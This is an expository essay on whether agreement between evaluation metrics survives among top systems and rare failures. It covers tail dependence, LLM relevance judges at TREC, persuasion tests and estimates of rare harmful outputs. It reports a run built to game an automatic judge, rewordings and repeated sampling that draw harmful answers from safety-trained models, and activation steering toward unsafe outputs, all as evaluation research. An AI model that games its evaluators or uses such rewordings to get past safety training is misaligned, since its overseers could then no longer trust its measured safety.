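Regression to the mean also limits what the critics can conclude. Lewis points out that the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet, even though some other option is probably better, because nobody knows which one it is. How far the expected value falls depends on the correlation r: something 4 standard deviations above average on one measure should be about 4r above average on the other. (Lewis uses R², the share of variance explained, where the formula needs r. An R² of 0.5 means a correlation of 0.71, so the expected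 value is 2.8 standard deviations above average rather than the 2 in the essay.)

In the graders' case, the answers in A's worst 0.1% average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean on A's scale and 3.03 on B's. The threshold for B's worst 0.1% is 3.09, so most of A's answers that fall outside B's worst 0.1% miss it narrowly. A's worst 0.1% would therefore still serve someone who wants a good sample of harmful answers, but someone who has to find every answer in B's worst 0.1% would miss more than half of them by reading only A's.

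### What a correlation leaves open

The overlaps so far depend on the scores being jointly normal. In *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (2010), Paul Embrechts, Alexander McNeil and Daniel Straumann accept ordinary correlation as a natural measure for normally distributed risks and the wider elliptical family, but they argue that risk managers need to understand dependence beyond correlation. They emphasise the copula, which for two graders is the joint distribution of their scores after each score is converted to its percentile among that grader's scores. The copula contains everything about how the graders' orders are related, and Kendall's tau and tail dependence are two different numbers calculated from it.

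The t-copula shows how much the two numbers can differ. Take the two normal scores and multiply both by the same random factor, which is usually near 1 but occasionally very large. When the factor is large, both scores tend to be extreme together. In a stock market, the factor might be a panic that enlarges every price movement on the same day. A parameter ν, the degrees of freedom, controls how often large factors occur, with smaller values making them more common. The coefficient is now positive:

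λ = 2F(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)))

Here ρ is the correlation of the normal scores, and F is the cumulative distribution function of Student's t with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With ρ = 0.9 and ν = 4, the term in brackets is −0.513 and λ is 0.63.

| Answers that each grader rates most harmful | Overlap, normal copula | Overlap, t-copula (ν = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 69% | 72% |
| Worst 1% | 54% | 66% |
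| Worst 0.1% | 44% | 64% |
| Worst one in a million | 26% | 63% |
| Limit | 0% | 63% |

Both columns have a correlation of 0.9 and a Kendall's tau of 0.71, so an evaluator who knows only these two numbers cannot tell which column applies. The columns are nearly the same at the worst 10%, where data are plentiful, and differ widely only at thresholds that few tests reach.

In artificial examples, overall agreement can be almost unrelated to agreement about the worst answers. Suppose B orders the answers exactly as A does, except that it reverses the order of the worst 1%. Only one pair in 10,000 changes, so tau is 0.9998, but the graders' worst 0.5% have no answers in common. Now suppose B matches A on the worst 1% and orders the rest at random. Tau is about 0.02, although the graders agree completely about the most harmful answers.

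A real pair of graders falls somewhere between these two cases, depending on what produces the extreme scores. Suppose each score is the sum of a part that both graders detect and a part specific to one grader. If only the shared part ever takes huge values, it produces nearly every extreme score, so the graders will agree at the extremes even if they often disagree about ordinary answers. The graders may instead agree about ordinary answers and put different ones at the top if only the specific parts take huge values. An evaluator can often learn more about agreement at the extremes by finding out why a grader's highest scores are high than by looking at the correlation.

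Financial markets seem closer to the first case. In *TailCoR*, Babić, Ley and colleagues (2023) studied daily returns on 21 stock indexes from 2000 to 2020. Their measure of joint extreme movements, which reflects both ordinary correlation and additional dependence at the extremes, rose during the 2007–08 financial crisis and again during the 2020 pandemic. An investor who relied on quiet years to judge how well holdings in several countries would protect against a crash would have been too optimistic.

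Tail dependence is difficult to measure because extreme observations are scarce. Babić and colleagues also tried an older measure, the correlation among observations beyond a high threshold, but three-year windows of daily data contained too few such observations to calculate it. Analysts can compensate for the shortage by assuming a particular copula, but that assumption then largely determines the result. A normal copula sets tail dependence to zero regardless of the data, while some methods from extreme value theory assume that it exists. Frahm, Junker and Schmidt (2005), in *Estimating the tail-dependence coefficient*, compared methods with strong and weak assumptions in simulations and found advantages and disadvantages in each.

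To separate the table's overlaps of 54% and 66% in the worst 1% by two standard errors, we need about 75 answers beyond the threshold, which means scoring about 7,500. Automatic graders can do that. But if the scores are for whole models, the most harmful 1% of a field of 61 is less than one model. The scores alone cannot establish tail dependence in a field of that size, so anyone who relies on it is assuming it.

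### Similar averages, different extremes

The discussion so far concerns two metrics that both measure the quantity of interest, at least roughly. But most metrics for AI systems are averages over a test, and an average can leave out the extremes entirely. If two averages both do so, neither provides information about the extremes, however closely they agree.

In two hypothetical ambulance dispatch systems, P and Q, the time to reach a caller is normally distributed. The mean is 10 minutes under P and 9.9 minutes under Q, and the standard deviations are 1 minute and 1.3 minutes. Q has the lower mean and median, and it reaches more callers within 10 minutes (53%, compared with 50% for P). An evaluator who saw that these three metrics agree might conclude that it doesn't matter which one is used.

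Suppose patients are in serious danger if the ambulance takes more than 14 minutes. This happens in about 3 calls in 100,000 under P and 81 in 100,000 under Q. Q leads on all three metrics but has about 25 times as many dangerous delays, and a modest difference in spread is enough to produce this gap.

An average limits the extremes only very loosely. If waiting times cannot be negative and their mean is 10 minutes, then by Markov's inequality at most 10/14 of them, or 71%, can exceed 14 minutes. If we also know that the standard deviation is 1 minute, Cantelli's inequality lowers that limit to 1/17, or about 6%. To get from there to 3 in 100,000, we have to assume a shape for the distribution.

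If P and Q had the same standard deviation, Q would have fewer delays beyond every threshold, and the ranking by averages would also hold for the extremes. Anyone who treats a ranking by averages as a ranking by extreme failures is assuming something like equal spread, usually without saying so. That may be reasonable for successive versions of one system that fail in the same ways, but it is riskier for systems with different designs, or when a change improves typical behaviour by making the system less predictable. Proper scoring rules respond to the spread of a forecast, but an average score can still give extreme events little weight.

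### When the inference is valid

Agreement between two metrics does justify using either one if one is a strictly increasing function of the other in every case that matters. For example, perplexity is the exponential of a model's average log loss, so algebra alone shows that the two metrics rank any set of models identically on the same text, including the best models and models that nobody has built yet.

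The increasing function has to relate the final scores of whole systems, not just the scores on each test item. Squared error rises with absolute error on every forecast, yet the two averages can rank forecasters differently. If one forecaster misses by 2 and 2, and another by 0 and 3, the second has the lower average absolute error (1.5 against 2) but the higher average squared error (4.5 against 4).

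The relation also has to hold in every setting where someone will use it. In the gene study by Panagopoulos and colleagues, the match between Precision and Overlap depended on the limit of 50 genes, so it did not meet this requirement.

Without an algebraic proof, the evaluator has to test the relation on real systems, and a small set of models provides less evidence than its number of pairs suggests. Twenty models form 190 pairs, but these are not independent because each model appears in 19 of them. Splitting the models at random into ten separate pairs gives ten independent comparisons. If the metrics agree on all ten, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. This bound applies only to models like those in the sample, and the next leading model may not be like them.

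Zhang and colleagues' benchmark table is nearly rank-one, so it comes close to meeting the condition. After equal preparation, a single pattern accounts for 86% of the variation. Any disagreement about the best models has to come from the other 14%, and we can't tell from the overall percentage which models the disagreement affects.

The choice of metric is also harmless if one system is at least as good as the other on every case and better on some. The evaluator then doesn't need a rank correlation, because a metric that rewards better performance on individual cases can't rank that system lower. Such metrics include a plain or weighted average, the worst result and the share of results beyond a threshold.

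To check for this kind of dominance, the evaluator has to run both systems on the same cases and look for reversals, cases where the system that is better overall does worse. One confirmed reversal refutes the claim. If 3,000 randomly chosen cases contain none, the evaluator can be 95% confident that reversals occur in fewer than about one case in 1,000, which is strong evidence about ordinary use but weak evidence about a failure that occurs once in 100,000 cases. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so the evaluator also has to sample each query repeatedly and compare how often each model fails. Few pairs of real systems would probably pass such a test.

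A weaker condition, stochastic dominance, may be more realistic. One system dominates another if, at every threshold, the share of its results that are worse than the threshold is no larger than the other system's share. The dominant system can still do worse on individual cases. Any metric that depends only on the overall distribution of results and penalises worse ones, such as the mean or the share of extreme failures, will never rank the dominated system higher. A metric that gives extra weight to certain cases, such as calls about children, may reverse the order.

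P and Q fail this condition because Q has fewer delays than P beyond any threshold below 10 minutes 20 seconds and more beyond any threshold above it. The evaluator has to compare the whole distributions instead of the averages to find this out, and the extremes are again the hardest part to check. In a trial of 1,000 calls, there is a 45% chance that Q causes no delay of more than 14 minutes. A few hundred calls to each system would show that Q's times vary more, which should prompt the evaluator to look further. But to estimate how many dangerous delays that implies, the evaluator would still have to assume a shape for the distribution or wait for more calls.

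## Does agreement hold among the best systems?

The fullest evidence comes from a dispute about how to evaluate search engines. To score a search engine, researchers need to know which documents are relevant to each query. For more than thirty years, the organisers of TREC have relied on people to decide this. A language model can do it almost instantly and far more cheaply. If its judgments produce the same ranking of search engines as people's judgments do, TREC may no longer need human assessors.

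### A language model in place of the assessors

*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea at TREC 2024. Nineteen teams submitted 77 runs, each containing one system's results for a shared set of queries. For 27 of the queries, assessors graded the retrieved passages from 0 (nothing to do with the query) to 3 (dedicated to the query and containing an answer). UMBRELA, a tool that sends each query and passage to OpenAI's GPT-4o, graded the same passages on the same scale. The researchers then scored every run twice, once with each set of grades, using nDCG@20, which is the DCG of the first twenty results divided by the highest DCG possible for that query.

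The two rankings had a tau of 0.89, so they ordered about 94% of pairs the same way. UMBRELA was more lenient than the assessors, and the rankings agreed much less within a single query, where tau averaged 0.55. Most of those differences cancelled out over 27 queries. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA's judgments can replace human ones for measuring how well whole runs perform.

People don't agree perfectly with one another either. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, cite an older comparison by Ellen Voorhees, in which the search engine rankings from two independent sets of human judgments agreed with a tau of about 0.90. They suggest this figure as a minimum for any replacement for human judgments, and UMBRELA very nearly reached it.

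Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, examined the top-ranked runs in the same data. Among the 20 runs that people ranked highest, tau was 0.51, so people and UMBRELA ordered about one pair in four differently. Among the top 15, tau was 0.56. The run that UMBRELA ranked first was fifth in the human ranking, and the run that people ranked first was sixth in UMBRELA's. Clarke and Dietz consider agreement essential among the top systems because researchers usually have to show that a new method beats the best existing ones. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites the figure of 0.51 as a reason to doubt automatic judgments when comparing systems near the state of the art.

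Clarke and Dietz also object that strong agreement can break down once developers build the judge into their systems. This needs separate evidence, since agreement among the leading systems may be weak simply because their scores are close.

### Coefficients that give the top more weight

Cutting the ranking off at 20 or 15 is arbitrary. Two other coefficients cover the whole ranking but penalise disagreements near the top more heavily. One is tau-AP, which compares a ranking with a reference ranking. For each system except the first, it takes the share of the systems placed higher that the reference also places higher. It then averages these shares and rescales the result to run from −1 to 1:

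τ_AP = (2/(n − 1)) · Σ C(i)/(i − 1) − 1, summing over places i = 2 to n

Here C(i) is the number of systems ranked above place i that the reference also ranks above the system at place i. One mistake at place 2 removes the whole share, because only one system is ranked above that place. At place 50, one mistake removes 1/49 of the share.

The other is rank-biased overlap (RBO), which compares the first d places of both rankings at every depth d:

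RBO = (1 − p) · Σ p^(d − 1) · A(d), summing over d = 1, 2, 3, …

A(d) is the share of the top d systems that the two rankings have in common, and p, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights shrink. RBO runs from 0 to 1. With p = 0.7, the first place carries about 52% of the total weight and the first four places carry 90%. In the earlier example of 20 models with the top five reversed, tau is 0.895, but tau-AP is 0.58 and RBO is 0.37. Reversing the bottom five instead gives the same tau, a tau-AP of 0.94, and an RBO above 0.99.

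Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025), in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, calculated all three for five years of another TREC competition, comparing official human judgments with labels from GPT-4. These are the results for nDCG:

| Year | Tau | Tau-AP | RBO (p = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 2020 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| 2021 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
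| 2022 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| 2023 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.69 |

Tau-AP is lower than tau every year, though sometimes only slightly. The gap is wider with average precision, between 0.08 and 0.15, and RBO never exceeds 0.52. Otero and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's labels cannot identify the best systems. The nDCG results are more mixed. The leaders were almost the same under both sets of labels in 2019 and 2021, but 2020 had the highest tau of the five years and the lowest overlap. RBO is also severe at this setting, since swapping the first two systems lowers it from 1 to 0.70.

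The researchers then checked whether the same differences between systems were statistically significant under both sets of labels. Among pairs with no significant difference under the human judgments, 54% to 94% differed significantly under GPT-4's labels, using nDCG. This was partly because GPT-4 had labelled many more queries, which makes small differences easier to detect. With equal numbers of queries, the rate was still 36% to 67%.

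Otero and colleagues call these false positives, but some may be real differences that there were too few human judgments to detect. People and GPT-4 also labelled entirely different queries, so some disagreement would remain even if GPT-4 judged exactly as people do. Comparing two separate sets of human-judged queries would have shown how much.

### Weak systems make agreement easy

Even a poor judge of relevance can tell a good search engine from a bad one. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) includes a baseline that keeps an initial 256 human judgments and marks every other document irrelevant. Its labels agree with the human ones less often than expected by chance, yet its ranking of the systems has a rho of 0.70 with the human ranking on precision and recall over the first 50 results. The 256 human judgments presumably help.

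Researchers in machine translation had met this problem earlier. They chose automatic metrics largely by how well the scores correlated with human ratings of competing translation systems. In 2020, Nitika Mathur, Timothy Baldwin and Trevor Cohn showed that a few unusually bad systems could produce much of a high correlation. For example, if ten systems have metric scores unrelated to their human ratings, adding an eleventh that is ten standard deviations worse on both raises the ordinary correlation from 0 to 0.90. Tau rises only to about 0.18, because the new system adds ten agreeing pairs to 45 that roughly cancel out. Tau is therefore much less sensitive to a single outlier, but a long tail of weak systems can still inflate it.

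The effect can occur without outliers, since a correlation falls in almost any narrow slice of the data, as it did for the two graders of harmful answers. Psychometricians call this restriction of range. The correlation falls because the differences between systems shrink while the errors stay the same size. Mathur and colleagues found unstable correlations among the best translation systems, but also in other small groups of systems of similar quality. We can therefore conclude little from a fall among the best systems until we know how large a fall to expect.

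For the TREC 2024 runs, we can make a rough estimate. Suppose the human and UMBRELA scores are jointly normal, with a correlation high enough to give a tau of 0.89 over the 75 runs that Clarke and Dietz analysed. The narrower range alone then lowers tau as follows:

| Runs compared | Expected tau | Observed tau |
|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Top 20 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
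| Top 15 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

Restriction of range explains the small fall in agreement among the top 60 systems. Among the top 20, it accounts for about half of the reversed pairs (12.5% expected, 24% observed). The rest could come from scores that were closer together than a normal distribution implies, from chance with only twenty systems, or from a real difference between what people and UMBRELA rate highly.

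### Separating noise from real disagreement

Clarke and Dietz concede that statistical noise could explain some of the differences, since people had judged only 27 queries. One way to check is to calculate a noise ceiling, the highest agreement we could expect from a test of a given size. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) do this in *BenchBrowser*, a tool that collects questions on a chosen topic from many benchmarks. They wanted to know whether the collected questions rank eight models in the same order as a dedicated benchmark. They repeatedly drew as many questions from the dedicated benchmark as they had collected, ranked the models on each draw and compared the result with the full benchmark's ranking. If these draws have an average tau of 0.8 with the full ranking, a tau of 0.75 for the collected questions is no cause for concern, but a tau of 0.2 means the collected questions probably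 measure something else. The gap between the collected questions' tau and the ceiling was small for some topics and large for others, and a few rankings even reversed.

A ceiling of this kind can be too high because the collected questions are a small sample too. A fair comparison would use two separate samples from the dedicated benchmark. Diddee and colleagues also report a check with samples of equal size. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of 108 data tables, measures agreement between rankings from separate subsets of its tables. It estimates that two benchmarks of finite size disagree with each other about 1.4 times as much as either disagrees with the ranking that unlimited tables would give.

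The right ceiling also depends on the study's design. Otero and colleagues compared labels on different queries, so two separate samples of human-judged queries would provide a suitable ceiling. At TREC 2024, people and UMBRELA judged the same queries, so a run that happened to suit those queries benefited under both. The relevant noise there is in the judgments, so the best ceiling would come from a second group of assessors grading the same passages. Upadhyay and colleagues say they lacked the time and money for this.

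Even without a second group, adding queries should average out random errors in the judgments but not a consistent preference for one kind of system. When Upadhyay and colleagues used random thirds of the queries, tau averaged 0.77. It rose to 0.81 with two thirds and 0.89 with all 27, so the share of reversed pairs fell from about 12% to 5.5%. If the disagreement came only from random errors, which shrink with the square root of the number of queries, the share would have fallen to about 7%. Over the whole field, the disagreement therefore behaved much like random error. The researchers didn't repeat this for the top 20, where a consistent preference would matter most.

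In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) report human and automatic scores for 46 runs on 22 long queries from the next year's competition, this time with several language models judging together. They call automatic judging a reliable substitute for human judging at the level of whole runs. On nDCG@30, the same ten runs lead both rankings, and the same two come first and second. Tau between the rankings is 0.81 among the top 20 runs but only 0.51 among the top ten.

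The reversals behind that second figure are mostly between nearly tied runs, although the figure looks as bad as Clarke and Dietz's. Ten of the 11 reversed pairs are among the runs that people placed fourth to ninth, whose human scores all lie between 0.644 and 0.657. A researcher who used only the automatic scores would have picked the same winner as the assessors. When the leaders are this close, a low tau shows that the judge cannot order them, but choosing the wrong one makes little difference.

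A very low tau can also come from a judge with different preferences. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five language models judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers from nine systems. People had already voted on the same pairs. Han and Kim had predicted that the median tau with the human ranking would exceed 0.8. The median was 0.67, and the individual judges' taus ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. They then simulated judges that made the same proportion of errors as the real ones, but at random. All five observed taus fell within the simulated range, so with nine systems, even a tau of 0.17 was not enough to prove that a judge's errors were systematic.

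Comparing the judges on individual pairs of systems was more informative. In 23 pairs, the human votes fairly clearly favored one system. Two of the judges reliably reproduced that preference on 22 of these pairs with only 25 verdicts each. GPT-6 Luna, the judge with a tau of 0.17, failed to do so on 16 pairs, even with the largest samples available, up to 100 verdicts. On such pairs, its verdicts either favor the other system or are too evenly split to show a preference. When they favor the other system, more verdicts only make the wrong answer more certain.

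### When the strongest models differ in a new way

Disagreement at the top sometimes has an identifiable cause. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine published persuasiveness tests on the same fifteen language models. In some tests, a model argues honestly for an opinion or tries to convince a simulated person to eat less meat. In others, it has to manipulate, for example by playing a con artist who talks another model into giving away money.

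Eight of the tests gave reliable scores, but their rankings agreed only weakly, with a mean rho of 0.25. Most of this agreement came from the weaker models. The mean was 0.35 among the ten smaller models that the researchers ran on their own machines, and 0.00 (interval −0.16 to 0.19) among the five frontier models. Most tests placed the smallest models near the bottom but disagreed about how to order the stronger ones.

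Five models is a very small sample, and restriction of range applies here as well. The researchers calculate that if noise were the only limit, any two of the eight tests could still correlate at 0.86 or more, but that ceiling is based on all fifteen models and would probably be lower for five models of similar ability.

The strongest models often refuse to manipulate, which is better evidence that the disagreement isn't just noise. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two on four of the five honest persuasion tests and among the bottom two on all three reliable manipulation tests. It declined every round of a game in which it had to trick another model into saying a secret word, scoring zero each time. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused outright, but when told to argue for a false claim, it corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue as told, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared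 with a median of 63% across the models.

Leaving out direct refusals raised the mean rho for the eight tests from 0.25 to 0.34. Counting only the paragraphs that supported the false claim, which also left out indirect refusals, raised that test's average correlation with the others from −0.26 to 0.38. These tests measure both ability and willingness. Weaker models differ mainly in ability, so the tests can agree about them, but the strongest models also differ in what they are willing to do. An evaluator who validated such tests on weak models would have had little chance to notice the effect of willingness.

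### When developers optimise for the judge

A judge that can't rank the best systems may still be good enough for coarser comparisons, but those can also fail once developers optimise for the judge. Clarke's team showed this at TREC 2024 with a run designed to score well with an automatic judge. They pooled the top 20 passages from 15 preliminary runs, used GPT-4o to grade them, and then had it compare the best ones in pairs. The run ranked 5th under UMBRELA and 28th under human assessors. The team didn't use UMBRELA's own instructions to GPT-4o, so a developer can do this without knowing exactly how the judge works. The run didn't affect the tau of 0.51, because the human assessors ranked it outside the top 20.

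The grades from TREC 2024 help to explain the gap. UMBRELA and the assessors both gave the highest grade to 263 passages, but UMBRELA also gave it to another 384 that the assessors gave the second-highest grade. A system that fills its first page with passages UMBRELA grades highest gets full marks from UMBRELA, though a person would give full marks to fewer than half of them. Such errors are ordinarily spread over all the systems and largely cancel out, but a system that selects passages by UMBRELA's grade gets more of the errors that raise its score.

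Clarke and Dietz also simulated what would happen if everyone did this. They reordered the results of every submitted run by UMBRELA's grades. The reordering consistently improved the runs according to the human judgments, so UMBRELA is a good tool for building a search engine. But when they used the same grades to score the reordered runs, the share of reversed pairs in the top 60 rose from 8% to 18%. Tau fell to 0.44 among the top 20 and −0.40 among the top five. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 under UMBRELA but between 0.68 and 0.72 under the human judgments.

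The negative tau is weak evidence, because two random orders of five systems would give a tau of −0.40 or lower about a quarter of the time. The reordering had also brought the leaders' human scores close together, so any judge would have struggled to rank them. The inflated scores are stronger evidence, because neither chance nor near-ties can explain why the judge gave almost perfect scores to twelve systems that people rated far from perfect. Still, this was a worst case, since each simulated system used the same grades that later determined its score.

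Another run from Clarke's team, with a milder result, used a language model to reorder the results of the organisers' baseline. Reordering moved them up from 9th to 4th place when people judged them and from 7th to 3rd when UMBRELA did, so both methods showed an improvement.

Developers can also favour a judge without meaning to. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, found that language models acting as judges were significantly biased towards search systems that use language models to order their results. Ordering results and judging them are nearly the same job, since both involve predicting how relevant a document is. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) used models built for ordering search results as judges, and they did better than UMBRELA in around 40–50% of cases.

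The two sides now largely agree on this point. Clarke co-wrote *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) with Nick Craswell, who had worked with Upadhyay on the original study. They accept that developers may build a judge like UMBRELA into a search engine, but they consider the same judge's scores invalid for evaluating that engine. They suggest either reserving one family of models for evaluation or taking a majority vote among several judges, excluding any related to the system under test. Neither fully solves the problem, because different models learn from much of the same text.

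Dietz and colleagues also warn against validating a judge on old systems. High agreement on 2024 runs shows that the judge could rank that year's systems, few of which contained anything like the judge. But later systems are likely to rely much more heavily on language models. Dietz and colleagues therefore propose that researchers jointly build new test collections every year, using recent systems and judges, and keep checking the judges against human judgments.

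## Does the order of models survive when the behaviour is rare?

A typical safety test puts each query to a model once and counts the unwanted answers. Suppose model A always fails on 2% of queries and never fails on the rest, while model B has a 0.1% chance of failing on any query. B looks 20 times safer than A on this test.

If users put the same queries to the models repeatedly, A fails on the same 2% every time. B fails on different queries each time, so after k attempts at each query it has failed at least once on a share 1 − 0.999^k of the queries.

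| Attempts per query | Queries on which A has failed | Queries on which B has failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 2% | 1.98% |
| 21 | 2% | 2.08% |
| 100 | 2% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 63% |

After 21 attempts, B has failed on more queries than A, although neither model has changed. Per-query risk is the probability that one sampled answer to a given query shows the unwanted behaviour, and it is distributed differently in the two models. A's risk is 1 on a few queries and 0 on the others, while B's is 0.001 on every query. After k attempts, a model has failed on a share 1 − E[(1 − r)^k] of queries, where r is the per-query risk and E is the average over queries. With k = 1, this share is the average risk. With large k, it depends mainly on how many queries have a risk below about 1/k, because the model has probably not failed on those yet. For a given average risk, the share is highest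 when every query has the same risk.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) find the same with real models in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. The order of models at one attempt may not hold at many, because the spread of per-query success rates determines how fast the overall success rate grows with more attempts.

Which order matters depends on the harm. If every bad answer does the same damage, A stays 20 times worse however often people ask, because it gives 20 times as many bad answers. If a persistent user needs only one bad answer, B is more dangerous from the 21st attempt on. A is also easier to repair, because a tester who asks each query once will find every query in the test on which it fails. The tester would need about a thousand attempts per query to see B fail on most of the queries.

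### One answer or ten thousand

Real models fall between A and B. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful queries to five fairly small open models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests. For each query, they first took a single answer by greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token, and then sampled 10,000 answers with ordinary randomness. An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful.

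| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Nine of the ten pairs of models have the same order in both columns. The other pair, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, tied on the greedy answers. With repeated sampling, Llama at first failed on fewer queries than Qwen, but after about 1,000 samples per query it failed on more.

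This result supports the argument from agreement. The greedy test took 10,000 times less compute and gave nearly the same order, and the only two models that swapped places had tied on it. Some luck was probably involved, though. The greedy rates amount to one failed query for Olmo-3-7B, three for Phi-4 and five each for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and these counts are too small to order the four models with confidence.

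Critics can point out that a developer who took 1.6% as the share of harmful queries that Llama-3.1-8B would ever answer would have underestimated that share by a factor of 46. No single correction works for every model, because the extra sampling multiplied the rate by 6 for Llama-3.2-1B and by about 60 for Olmo-3-7B. Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B were two queries apart on the greedy answers and 47 percentage points apart after 10,000 samples.

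Errors by the judge may account for part of the increase. If a judge flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would mistakenly flag at least one answer to 63% of queries. But suppose false alarms were equally common for all five models and every flagged answer from Olmo-3-7B was a false alarm. False alarms would then explain only about 18 of the 74 points for Llama-3.1-8B, so most of the increase is probably real.

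### Estimating a risk too rare to sample

Sampling 10,000 answers to every query is expensive, and it is still too few for the rarest failures. If a model answers a query harmfully once in 10,000 times, a sample of 500 answers has a 95% chance of containing no harmful one. Angell and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, an old statistical method for rare events. They sample from a less safe version of the model and correct for the difference:

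1. They create the unsafe version by activation steering. They compare the model's average internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then add the difference while the model is writing.
2. They keep this version close to the original, either by blending the two models' probabilities for each token or by letting the unsafe version write only the opening of each answer. They use a tenth of the queries to find the settings that should give the least noisy estimates.
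3. They sample k answers to a query from the unsafe version, and the judge marks each one as harmful or harmless.
4. They give each harmful answer x a weight p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability that the original model would write exactly that answer and q(x) is the same probability for the unsafe version.
5. They add up the weights and divide by k, so the harmless answers count as zeros.

As a formula, with h(x) equal to 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one:

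estimated risk = (1/k) · Σ h(x) · p(x)/q(x), summing over the k sampled answers

The weights correct for the steering. If the unsafe version writes an answer 2,000 times as often as the original does, each occurrence counts for 1/2,000. Suppose this is true of every harmful answer, and a fifth of the unsafe version's answers are harmful. A sample of 500 will then contain about 100 harmful answers, whose weights add up to 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original model's risk of one in 10,000.

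The estimate is correct on average as long as the unsafe version can write every answer that the original can, but a single run can still be far off. If the original model sometimes gives a kind of harmful answer that steering makes rarer, most runs will miss it and underestimate the risk.

In tests, the estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts in reply to harmless but leading questions, and it helped most where the behaviour was rarest. However, the comparison on harmful queries leaves out queries where 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so it doesn't test the method on risks far below one in 10,000, though some of the published estimates are as low as five in a trillion.

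The cheaper estimates allowed the researchers to study how much the wording of a query matters. They had another language model reword 309 of the queries in 25 ways each without trying to make them more effective. This often changed the risk by several orders of magnitude. These are the estimates for one randomly chosen query, which asks how to demean someone because of their gender:

| Model | Risk with the original wording | Risk with the riskiest of 25 rewordings |
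|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 |
| Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0015 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0014 |

Qwen2.5-7B looks like the safest of the three on the original wording, but its riskiest rewording is about a hundred times as dangerous as the other models' riskiest. On the other query the study presents this way, it is the riskiest of the three in both columns. Such reversals may largely cancel out over hundreds of queries, which would explain why the overall order in the first table was so stable. They matter more to an evaluator who is worried about one kind of request and has only a few test queries for it.

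### The riskiest query in a larger set

A deployed model also receives far more queries than any test contains, and some will be riskier than the riskiest in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast how much riskier. They measure the risk r of each test query and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln r), which rises with the risk. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions, once the score is high enough, the logarithm of the share of queries above it falls linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. To forecast the score of the riskiest of n queries, they use the line to find the score that a share 1/n of queries should exceed.

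If the line is right, −ln r for the riskiest query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose this factor is one half for a model C. If its riskiest query in 100 has a risk of 10⁻⁸ and its riskiest in 1,000 has a risk of 10⁻⁴, we should expect the highest risk to be 10⁻² in 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ in 100,000. For a model D, the factor might be 0.8.

| Number of queries | Riskiest query for C | Riskiest query for D |
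|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻² | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹ | 3 × 10⁻³ |

By this measure, C looks a thousand times safer than D in a test of 100 queries, but it is more than 30 times as risky in a deployment of 100,000 queries. As with A and B, the order depends on the scale, but here the scale is the number of different queries rather than the number of attempts at each.

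Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, some with only 100 test queries, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50.

For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries, so that ordinary queries largely determined the forecast. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. It underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous error, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the top ten. The gap between the two methods was larger when they were used to forecast how many queries would exceed a high level of risk that hardly any test query had reached. With 1,000 test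 queries, the line was off by a factor of about 6 on average and the bell curve by a factor of about 11,000. The bell curve did worse than with 100 test queries, probably because larger tests left only rarer events to forecast. These results support the critics' claim that typical behaviour is a poor guide to the extremes, at least when an evaluator extrapolates from it with a standard curve.

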